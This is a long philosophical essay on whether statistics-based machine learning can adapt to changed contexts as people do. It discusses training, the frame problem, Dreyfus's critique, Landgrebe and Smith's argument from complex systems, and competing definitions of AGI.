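# Can machine learning from statistics generalise as people do when the context changes?

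## The argument and the terms it uses

Statistics-based machine learning is the method behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence, including chatbots, translation programs and image recognisers. Developers collect a large sample of data and have a computer set a system's internal numbers so that its average error on the sample is small, rather than writing rules for the task themselves. Critics have long doubted that this method can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. Their doubt concerns context, the situation that determines what a word, fact or action means and what matters. People keep revising their view of which situation they are in, and the critics argue that a system built from the statistics of past data cannot do this well enough. Defenders reply that situations have much in common, so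 a system trained on enough of them learns a general way of working out new ones.

### How training works

A program that estimates house prices shows the method at its simplest. Its data are past sales, each with a floor area, a location and a price. The program is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights, which start at random values. For each sale the formula yields an estimate, and the error is the gap between the estimate and the real price. A training procedure works out, for every weight, whether nudging it up or down would lower the average error, nudges it that way, and starts again. In symbols, for n examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, training searches for weights w that make

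(1/n) · Σ error(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where f_w is the formula with those weights. A neural network is a much longer formula of the same kind, arranged in layers, and large ones have many billions of weights.

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave "mat" a probability of 0.1 after "the cat sat on the", the error is about 2.3. Once training has raised that probability to 0.5, the error is about 0.7. The text already contains the correct next token,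 so nobody has to label anything and developers can train on a large part of the internet. Earlier systems typically learned one task each from labelled examples but, to general surprise, models that learned only to predict text could handle a vast range of tasks.

A component called attention is part of the explanation. It uses information from earlier tokens to update the numbers that represent each token. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the numbers for "bat" may at first represent features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appeared earlier, attention may remove the animal features.

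Developers then train the model further. They show it instructions with good responses, have people rate its answers and adjust the weights towards the answers people prefer, and train it to write out intermediate reasoning before it replies. Some of this later training uses the model's own output. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, describes one such loop in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which a model generates new tasks, solves them, has a program check the solutions, and trains on the reasoning that led to them. "Past data" therefore now includes a good deal that no person wrote, which matters when critics say that such systems can only reuse the past.

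Training aims at generalisation, which means good performance on cases not included in training. The easier kind involves new cases from the same distribution, the pattern of how often each sort of example occurs. A program that has learned to predict prices from a city's sales in May should do well on other sales from that May. A fresh random sample of those sales can show how well, because the program's average error on the sample approaches its true average error as the sample grows. This guarantee does not extend to a different distribution, such as sales in the same city after its largest employer closes, without an assumption about how the two distributions are related. Average error can also hide failures in rare situations, since failing every time in a situation that makes up one case in 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points to a model's error rate.

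### One remark in three situations

Anna opens her front door to Ben and says, "You're early." A neighbour on the stairs takes this as a plain remark about the time. Then the neighbour learns that Anna had asked Ben to come at six, and it is now seven. The remark now seems sarcastic, the strain in Anna's voice sounds like annoyance, and Ben seems to owe her an apology. Then the neighbour looks through the door and sees a dozen people crouching behind a sofa. It is Ben's birthday, and because he is always late, Anna has planned the surprise for half past seven. So he really is early, the strain in her voice is panic, and the neighbour can help by keeping him talking on the stairs.

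The neighbour redefined the context twice, and each time different facts became relevant. The wording of the remark stayed the same, but Anna's emotion, the cause of her tone and the right thing to do all changed together, which is why critics treat causes, emotions and decisions as one problem.

Using a context that is given and noticing that a different context applies are separate abilities, and a reasoner can have one without the other. If somebody had mentioned the party beforehand, the neighbour would have needed only the first. A model does something similar when it picks the right sense of "bat" because "baseball" came earlier. Noticing is harder because the current view of a situation determines which details look safe to ignore, and the detail that should overturn that view may be among them. Sarcasm already explained everything the neighbour had heard, so whatever lay behind the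 sofa seemed irrelevant. This is close to what philosophers and computer scientists call the frame problem, which is how a reasoner knows which facts matter without checking them all. Test questions that lay out the whole situation mostly measure the use of a given context, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can notice a different one.

### The argument in four steps

1. People understand causes, emotions and decisions by redefining context.
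2. A system that learns by fitting past data can only reuse contexts which that data represents.
3. AGI must cope with contexts which the data does not represent.
4. So fitting past data cannot, on its own, produce AGI.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3. Step 1 supports step 3, because if human intelligence works by redefining context, a machine with human breadth needs some equivalent. The words "on its own" in step 4 allow for a system that combines fitting with something else, such as hand-built rules or a body that explores the world.

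Critics can cite the ARC Prize Foundation in support of step 2. In March 2026 it wrote that base models, which answer without reasoning first, are limited to memorising and interpolating patterns from their training data. But in the same paper it credited models that reason before answering with some real ability to adapt to new tasks, though they did so reliably only where the base model knew the domain well and training could use an exact check of right and wrong. This is a much weaker claim than step 2, and it covers only the models of spring 2026.

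The argument works only if steps 2 and 3 are both true under the same reading of "represents". No training text contains Anna's doorway, though thousands contain sarcasm, lateness and surprise parties. If data represents a context only when it contains that exact combination, step 2 is hard to believe, because models routinely deal sensibly with prompts that nobody had written before. If data represents a context whenever it contains the elements and the ways of combining them, step 2 is far more plausible. But step 3 then becomes doubtful, because it requires AGI to handle situations that no recombination of past ones would produce, and it is not obvious that people can.

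The main reply denies step 2. On this view, contexts share structure, and a model trained on enough of them learns both particular contexts and how to infer a context. Supporters point to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt while its weights stay the same.

Another reply accepts that machines depend on past patterns and adds that people do too. The neighbour understood the crouching guests because surprise parties were familiar. Someone from a place without them might have gone on hearing sarcasm, or suspected a burglary. If human flexibility amounts to no more than this, fitting could in principle supply everything step 1 describes. Critics answer that machines need far more data. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi argues that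 an infant learns a language from so little that it must be recognising patterns, whereas a language model relies on the amount of data. The disparity is real, but it shows only that the two learn differently. Tests can address the separate question of whether the learner that needs more data ends up less able to handle a new situation.

### What counts as general intelligence

Step 3 is about AGI, a term people define differently. Some claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on a profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns, did not, and the claim could not be judged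 under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The scoring is one author's own, but the pattern is easy to reproduce with two definitions that matter in the present debate.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. The idea comes from the researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills. In its *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It argues that developers with unlimited training data can bring a system to any level of skill at a task, which hides how well the system generalises.

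Under this definition, step 3 is true almost by stipulation, since "any skill" includes skills for situations that no data covers, so the whole argument depends on step 2. A benchmark can show that a system falls short of the definition, but no finite set of tests can establish that it can learn anything a person can. This became a practical issue in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% with a harness (the software around a model in a test) that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with one that let it carry forward only its own notes. With the first harness, at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the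 games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that on the day of the launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time and perhaps to that model.

The other definition is behavioural. In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that AGI had already arrived. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, meaning competence across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They judge what is sufficient by clear cases, above all individual humans. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the commentary for their university, they do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of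 working, or superhuman ability. They rank the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that language models had reached the first two. They argue that people infer intelligence in one another from behaviour and should not demand more of machines.

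By this standard, step 3 is much weaker. Every person would be lost in some unfamiliar situations and still counts as generally intelligent, so a machine may be lost in some too. And if the four are right about current models, step 4 is already false, unless a critic holds that training on feedback is more than fitting. A comparison in the commentary shows how far apart the two definitions are. A chess master who needed ten years to reach a given strength plays just as well as one who needed a single year, but by ARC Prize's definition the one-year learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. The speed of learning matters when contexts change, because a person who works out what is going on too late to act has not coped with the change.

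In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the behavioural standard itself. He argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law, and that it takes a further inference to conclude that it does know the law. This inference is especially weak for language models because engineers optimise them to produce the signs that observers take for intelligence. It is circular to use the same tests to build the system and to judge it.

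The charge of circularity is a good one against any test that developers can train towards. ARC Prize found Google's Gemini 3 using the colour code of ARC's older puzzles, which the prompt had not mentioned, and took this as strong evidence that puzzle data was well represented in the model. The charge is much weaker where success does not depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio grants this for computer code, which runs or does not run. It also holds for mathematics. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude, and that proof was not available for any model to imitate. But a famous conjecture is also a context given in full, with the question and the standard of success fixed in advance. Salvaggio's objection still applies to work such as consoling a lonely person, where part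 of the task is to see what the situation calls for and no outside check exists.

### Understanding as ability and as internal model

Two accounts of understanding underlie this dispute. On the ability account, understanding a situation means being able to answer questions about it, predict what follows and act well in it, even as details vary. On the internal-model account, a system understands a situation only if its success comes from an inner representation that tracks how the parts of the situation relate to one another.

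The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same discussion at Daily Nous, defends a view close to the second with an old thought experiment. Imagine a look-up table so large that it lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. Its answers would be as good as a person's, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only when we have reason to think it was produced by something appropriately similar to human thinking. Chen and his co-authors, in the *Nature* commentary, credit a system with a world model if it can tell how things would turn out under other conditions, which in effect makes the internal model part of the ability.

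Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, illustrate the distinction with two experiments. In 1964, two psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort pictures they had never seen, but this is little evidence that they could reason about people. In a 2025 comparison, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict, even when the uncertainty was noted in the material.

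That result suggests why the internal-model account matters even to someone who cares only about performance. Two systems can give the same answers on every case in a test and differ on the first case outside it, and how they work internally is the best clue to which will fail. An incomplete look-up table fails on any input it does not list, while a system that represents how the parts of a situation depend on one another has some chance of handling a new input.

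Step 2 is a claim of this kind, about what fitting can build inside a system, and the training objective alone does not establish it. Keller and Eisenmann argue that critics who infer mere memorisation from the simple goal of predicting the next token misunderstand optimisation, because a simple goal does not limit a large network to simple means. Researchers who have looked inside language models have found artificial neurons that respond to specific concepts, and circuits that carry out reasoning in several steps. Those findings count against the view that the models are pure look-up tables, but they do not show that the same machinery would detect the people behind the sofa.

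## Hubert Dreyfus on knowing what matters in a situation

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, argued for about fifty years that computers lack the human ability to see which facts matter. He first criticised the standard method of the 1960s, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for a machine to follow. When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, welcomed them as an improvement but warned that they might face the same problem. Their argument about networks, which builds on the earlier one about rules, bears directly on step 2, the claim that a system fitted to past data can reuse only the contexts which that data represents.

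### Rules that need further rules

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus gives the example of betting on horses. A bettor can usually rely on a horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program would never finish examining every such possibility, but if it left them out, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent bettor would notice. Dreyfus argued that everyday life, unlike chess, has no closed list of possibly relevant facts, and that people manage because they keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness without checking them one by one.

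Dreyfus concluded that giving a program rules for which facts to check leads to an endless series of further rules unless the programmer decides what is essential, in which case the programmer has done the part that needed intelligence. Suppose a programmer adds a rule to ask about allergies when goldenrod is in flower. The program must then determine whether that rule applies today, since heavy rain may have cleared the pollen. For this it needs another rule, which has exceptions of its own. Dreyfus thought that people's needs let them stop the series. Someone feels vaguely that a situation is unsatisfactory, tries things, and often discovers the need only when something meets it.

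Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long rebuttal in 1968, now available as Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He complained that Dreyfus took his own failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. The complaint is fair against any claim of impossibility. The regress shows that explicit rules cannot all depend on further explicit rules, but a machine could end the series with something other than a rule, as a brain evidently does. In the 1965 report, Dreyfus had already accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, and denied only that anyone could do it in practice.

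Dreyfus thought that in people the series ends with the background, meaning the skills, habits and purposes that they bring to a situation and that make some facts stand out before any reasoning begins. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he described this as orderly behaviour without rules, and tied what a situation means to human needs. He drew on Martin Heidegger and the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, both of whom held that everyday understanding consists mostly of practice. Knowing-how is skill, such as carrying a full cup across a room, whereas knowing-that is knowledge of facts one could state, such as the boiling point of water. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids for years learns typical responses to typical cases, and may never acquire anything like a theory of physics. Dreyfus noted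 in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that experience helps a skilled person see what matters more easily, whereas every fact added to a database gives the program more to search through.

### The frame problem

The frame problem was originally a much narrower problem with using logic to describe how actions change the world. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that they also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. In one example, they had to add that a person still has a telephone after looking up a number. Describing 50 actions and 200 changeable facts could require 10,000 such statements, one for each combination of action and fact. Logicians later replaced most of these statements with a general default that a fact persists unless some action changes it. Early versions of this default gave wrong answers in some simple stories, but by the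 end of the 1990s some versions worked for a wide range of cases.

Philosophers adopted the name for a wider problem, which Daniel Dennett illustrated in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to get the battery. It has stored the fact that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along, and the explosion destroys it. The designers then build a second robot, which deduces the consequences of its actions before it acts. It has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on another such proof, when the bomb goes off. The third robot is designed to sort consequences into relevant and irrelevant. The bomb goes off while this robot is still outside the room, marking thousands of consequences as things to ignore.

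Assuming by default that things stay the same would save the second robot from having to prove anything about the walls, but it would not help the third. Ignoring a fact saves no time if the robot must first examine it to find that it is irrelevant. The robot has to examine the bomb while leaving almost everything else unexamined. Some cognitive scientists call this ability relevance realisation.

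In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, proposed storing knowledge in packages he called frames. Each frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and what to expect in it. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) objected that a program would need further frames to recognise which frame applied. The neighbour on Anna's stairs had this difficulty, because nothing they overheard gave them a reason to use the birthday frame.

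The "Heideggerian" researchers of the title had accepted Dreyfus's criticism and built robots and programs that responded to their surroundings directly, without an internal model. He thought they had avoided the problem, because designers still fixed in advance which features the system could respond to. He argued that to do better, they would have to model a body very like ours, with its needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background.

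### Which generalisation a network learns

Neural networks seemed to avoid these problems because nobody has to write rules for them. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that the success of neural networks might vindicate Heidegger and Wittgenstein by showing that intelligent behaviour needs no theory of the world. But they had doubts about generalisation. Everyone agreed that a network should extend what it had learned to new cases of the same type, but it was unclear what counts as the same type.

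Examples alone do not determine which rule to generalise by. After 1, 2, 4, the next number is 8 if the rule is doubling, and 7 if each step is one larger than the last. People rarely notice this ambiguity because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. Even in small problems, the number of rules that fit is enormous. Suppose a network sorts objects into two classes using ten yes-or-no features. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible objects. If training fixes the answer for 100 of them, there are 2⁹²⁴ ways to sort the other 924, a number with 279 digits, and all of them fit the examples perfectly. So when a network gives an unexpected answer, it may have generalised by a different rule rather than failed to generalise.

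Designers responded by restricting a network's structure so that it could learn only rules from a family they considered sensible, called the hypothesis space. After enough examples, only one rule in the family still fits, and the network gives the answers its designer wanted. The brothers replied that such a network shows the intelligence its designer built in for one context. Much of human intelligence lies in generalising to suit the context, and a network limited to a family of rules chosen beforehand cannot adapt to a different one.

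In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) pointed out that networks trained on the same cases from different starting weights could give the same answers on all of those cases and completely different answers on new ones. They added that the few successes of the day came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on a further test.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote in 1988 that a network might have to share the size, structure and initial connections of the human brain to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, it would also have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a body that moves and can be injured as ours can. Hubert Dreyfus later gave the example of symmetry, which our bodies lead us to notice, so that we normally see mirror images as similar. A system that treated mirror images as different, but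 grouped together all objects with any red on them, would make no logical mistake, but people would still call it stupid.

Dreyfus also doubted that a trained network could detect when its training no longer applied. He argued that if a person picks the examples and marks the right answers, that person supplies the intelligence and the network merely captures it. When the world changes, as it did in the oil crisis of 1973, even the trainer may no longer know the right answers.

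Dreyfus thought reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards, was a small step in the right direction, because the rewards change when the world does. But the system still has to learn which features of a situation matter. It can keep statistics on each feature, but some features matter only in combination, and 30 yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways. The problem is also circular, because which features are relevant depends on the kind of situation, and one can tell what kind it is only from the relevant features. Adding more facts only gives the system more to choose from. Dreyfus imagined a baseball manager with a computer full of batting averages, who must decide whether to go by a player's overall average, his average in day games or his average against left-handed pitchers.

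These arguments vary in strength. It is a mathematical fact that many rules fit any sample, but this holds for people too. A child also sees finitely many examples, so evolution, a body and upbringing must favour some generalisations over others. Any learner therefore needs some such bias, and a learner that is useful to people needs a bias close to theirs. It does not follow that only a humanlike body can supply it. The Dreyfus brothers wavered on this, writing "perhaps" in 1988 and "must" in their 1992 article. Language models have no such body, and their structure is unlike the brain's, yet they usually group things as people do. The point about combinations was partly a prediction about hardware. Dreyfus allowed that the brain probably does gather statistics in vaguely this way, but thought that computers would not match its capacity in the foreseeable future.

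### The network that learned the weather

The brothers illustrated their argument with a story in which the US Army trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with half-hidden tanks from those of the same forest without tanks. The network also correctly sorted some pictures that the researchers had held back from training, but when they took new photographs, it failed completely. Eventually somebody noticed that all the original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

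There is no good evidence that this happened. Dreyfus and his brother called it a legend in their 1992 article, but Dreyfus told it as fact in his book of the same year. Gwern Branwen, in the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected more than twenty versions. They differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or the way somebody developed the film. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. Branwen's best guess at the origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier, after a talk, he had suggested from the audience that the network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Laveen Kanal and a colleague did build a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but Kanal remembered it as a success. Jeff Kaufman,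 in *Detecting Tanks*, found a widely used set of images that looked like a possible source, but the brothers' 1992 article ruled it out.

Milder versions of the fault do occur, and Branwen's essay lists several. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed in 2011 that a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs was 57% accurate on that collection but only 36% accurate on another. In a 2019 comparison, an older kind of image classifier identified horses by a copyright watermark. A neural network given the same task relied on the horse itself, though it may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

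If a network has learned to tell tanks from empty woods by brightness, more varied pictures help. Once the training set includes tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine, the brightness rule no longer fits, and the network can discard it without having a body. Dreyfus could answer that somebody had to know to vary the weather. But in a million photographs taken by thousands of people, the weather varies without anyone choosing it, as do many things nobody thought of. Conditions that were the same for all the photographers, such as the state of the world before an oil crisis, still don't vary.

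### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Rule-based programs use symbols that mean the same wherever they occur, and then need further rules to adjust for context. In the late 1980s the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described how a network could do without symbols of this kind. Take the pattern of activity that represents a cup of coffee, with small features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell and a porcelain surface. Then subtract the pattern for an empty cup:

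coffee (in a cup) = cup with coffee − cup without coffee

The remainder is coffee as it is in a cup, a hot brown liquid with curved sides. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves something more like dry granules. The two remainders have a family resemblance, but no fixed core has to recur in every context. Because context is part of the representation from the start, no rule has to add it later.

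Smolensky was answering Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thought has a systematic structure which networks do not explain. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is to be expected if thoughts consist of symbols, because both thoughts contain the same parts with the same meanings. A network may have both abilities, but it could equally have learned only one. In a 1990 paper, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin applied the objection to the coffee example. If the pattern for coffee changes with context, no single part recurs, and a network that handles one combination may fail on the next.

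Language models provide some support for both sides. Attention produces such context-dependent patterns, as with "bat" near "baseball", and the models handle vast numbers of new sentences, so representations that vary with context evidently allow flexible recombination. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking what guarantees it. Training makes a model systematic only to the extent that this lowers its error, so gaps may remain. Researchers must look for them, for instance by changing one detail of a familiar question.

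### What text carries over from its writers

Dreyfus died in 2017, before chatbots built on language models were widely available. In *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, Martin and Williams (2025) considered how his arguments apply to these chatbots. They began by correcting a myth about chess. In 1965 Dreyfus reported that a program had lost to a ten-year-old novice, and journalists later turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He accepted that a computer could play chess in principle, though he classed chess among the games uncomputable in practice.

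Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through enormous numbers of possible moves and stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position had come up before, the program checked what the players had done and how the games had ended, gave successful moves a bonus, and sometimes played one without any search. Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus had overlooked this possibility. He held that experts cannot put their know-how into rules, and doubted that a machine could benefit from it in any other way. But a program can use records of what experts did without anyone having to state the know-how. In their view, language models use a similar technique on a larger scale, drawing on text that carries traces of countless people's sense of what matters.

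People's feedback carries such traces too. Dreyfus objected in 1992 that reinforcement learning needs a rule for how good each action is, and that no simple objective rule exists outside games, because people sense directly what is appropriate through their needs and emotions. Training on people's ratings of answers avoids this problem because nobody has to state the rule.

On Dreyfus's view, things matter to people because they have something to lose, and a model trained on their words has at most learned what they paid attention to, which is only a trace of the background. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) make a related point in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, where they say they think models borrow meaning from the experience of the people who wrote the text. They compare two routes from a person's situation to claims about the world. On the first, the person consults and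 interprets reliable human writing. On the second, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. They count the model's answer as sound if the first route supports every claim in it.

Several situations may lead people to type the same prompt, and the model receives only the prompt. To be safe, it can make only the claims that the first route supports in all of those situations:

Safe(c) = ⋂ Human(h), over every situation h that leads to prompt c

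Human(h) is the set of claims that the first route supports in situation h. A prompt containing only Anna's words and a description of her tone of voice would fit both sarcasm and a surprise party, and few claims about her feelings would be true in both. The neighbour can also look through the door to see which it is.

This contrast depends partly on how Floridi and colleagues set up the comparison, in which people have a direct link to the world through experience and the model has none. A model that works through a camera, or asks a question before it answers, has more information than the first prompt gives it. What writers leave out is harder to replace. People seldom write down what everyone present can see or what any body can feel, so the record may be thinnest where people rely most on background understanding. Volume compensates to some extent, because somewhere in billions of pages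 somebody explains even the obvious. But no amount of text can record a change that has not happened yet. When Deep Blue met a position that none of its stored games contained, it had to fall back on search. A language model in a new kind of situation also needs something besides the record, and its defenders hold that training on enough different contexts supplies it.

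## Landgrebe and Smith on why minds cannot be modelled

Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), argue that nobody could write a program with human intelligence, because no mathematics can describe a mind well enough. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded a German AI company that serves insurers and other businesses. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Both expect a great deal from AI in narrow tasks, but they consider AGI as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. By AGI they mean a machine at least as intelligent as people, or one that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

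Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can do only what some mathematical model describes.
2. To match human intelligence, it would need a model that predicts the behaviour of the human mind and body well enough to reproduce it.
3. The human mind and body form a complex system, and so does much of the world they deal with.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough for this.
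5. So no computer can match human intelligence.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that mathematics cannot predict reliably. The claim about the limits of models is then true almost by definition. The claims that need defending are that minds are complex in this sense and that a machine would have to predict one.

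### Complex systems and misleading averages

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, such as the planets orbiting the sun. A few fixed variables describe the planets' motion, and the same laws would hold if the whole solar system were somewhere else. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists seven ways in which a complex system is different. Its parts, and even the kinds of part it has, come and go. Different kinds of part interact in their own ways, as proteins do in a cell. Several basic physical forces act at once, a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can have large effects later. The argument about learning rests mainly on the other two properties, context-dependence and non-ergodicity.

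A system is context-dependent if its parts and their interactions change with its surroundings. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) gives the example of a housefly that behaves erratically when caught behind a window pane. Context in this sense is broader than the situation that gives a remark its meaning, but it includes that situation. For example, the neighbour on Anna's stairs behaves differently after seeing the guests behind the sofa.

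A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories it might have had:

(1/T) · ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows

The left side is the average over a single history of length T, and E[X] is the average across all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 6,000 times and 6,000 people who roll it once each will both average about 3.5.

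In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters as an example of a process that is not ergodic. In each round, a fair coin toss determines whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6.

Average across players: ½ · 1.5 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.05

Long-run growth for one player: √(1.5 · 0.6) ≈ 0.949

If a thousand people each play one round with £100, they end with about £105 on average. Someone who used that average to forecast 100 rounds would expect to finish with about £13,000. But the typical player finishes with about 52 pence, and only about one in seven finishes with more than £100. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

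The gamble shows that an average can mislead, but it does not show that past data are useless. A player who averages the logarithms of the two multipliers gets about −0.053 per round, which correctly predicts ruin. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much more regular than a real complex system, for which they think no such correction exists.

They then turn to machine learning, where a low average error on one distribution may not carry over to another. They argue that a non-ergodic process keeps producing cases from outside the original distribution, so success in training and testing does not guarantee success on later cases. However, non-ergodicity alone does not have this effect. In the gamble, the chances are the same in every round, and a program could learn them from a few hundred rounds. The distribution changes only if the system being modelled changes, for instance by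 acquiring new kinds of part or entering new contexts. So the argument depends on context-dependence, and even then it does not show how often a trained system would fail.

### Conversation as the test case

*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) makes fluent conversation a requirement for AGI and argues that no machine can meet it. The conversation must be spoken and could be of any length. The machine would be able to see the other person, who must not have to make allowances for it.

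One of their examples is the remark "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall." Two British tourists in France who say this may be worried about when the Somme battlefield memorials close, while two truck drivers from Oklahoma may be worried about traffic between Paris, Texas, and Abbeville, Louisiana. Conversations also create contexts of their own. Suppose Mary says something in the seventh round of a conversation that makes sense only in light of the third. Her remark reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and he replies with that in mind. His reply seems natural to him but surprises her, and it changes what the next remark will mean.

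Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of conversations could be representative, because conversations are as varied as human life and the variety keeps growing. Recordings also leave out how Jack understood Mary's remark, though his reply depended on it. Their book describes the source of such data as a "constantly changing, evasive distribution" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, 2023).

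In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith could point to one method of handling context that worked. Developers write a library of contexts, and a program sorts each incoming message and loads the background knowledge that fits. This was good enough for insurance letters, which tend to be repetitive, but nobody could write a library that covered open conversation. The objection is sound and resembles Dreyfus's objection to Minsky's frames, but it applies only to contexts that somebody has to store beforehand. A model that could work out a new context from the conversation would not need the library.

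Some of the mathematical obstacles have turned out to apply to older methods but not to language models. Landgrebe and Smith stressed that conversation lacks the Markov property, because its next state depends on more than its present state. Language models do not assume this property. Attention can draw on any earlier part of a conversation that still fits in the prompt, so the third round is still available in the seventh.

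They also called replies like Jack's erratic, and compared them to the decay of a radioactive atom, which no earlier event causes. But the comparison weakens their argument, because although nobody can predict when one atom will decay, the share of a large sample that decays in an hour is highly predictable. The same paper even gives radioactive decay as an example of something that equations describe well. Mary could not predict Jack's reply either. She only has to make sense of it once she hears it, perhaps by asking what he means, and a machine in her place would have the same task.

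To be useful, a sample of conversations has to capture patterns that last while the topics change, such as how people clear up a misunderstanding, but it need not contain every future conversation. Landgrebe and Smith show that topics and contexts are endless, but they don't show that these patterns change as fast as topics and contexts do.

### Matching an ability without copying a brain

Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the strict mathematical sense, and cite Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport replies that they offer no comparable proof. They mostly show that existing mathematics is inadequate, and they appeal to the authority of two physicists, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, to rule out future mathematics. He adds that Stefan Thurner and his colleagues, whose textbook on complex systems they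 rely on, call such systems algorithmic and reject the idea that nobody can understand them. Other critics have since offered a theorem about how hard it is to learn humanlike behaviour from data, but it does not depend on non-ergodicity.

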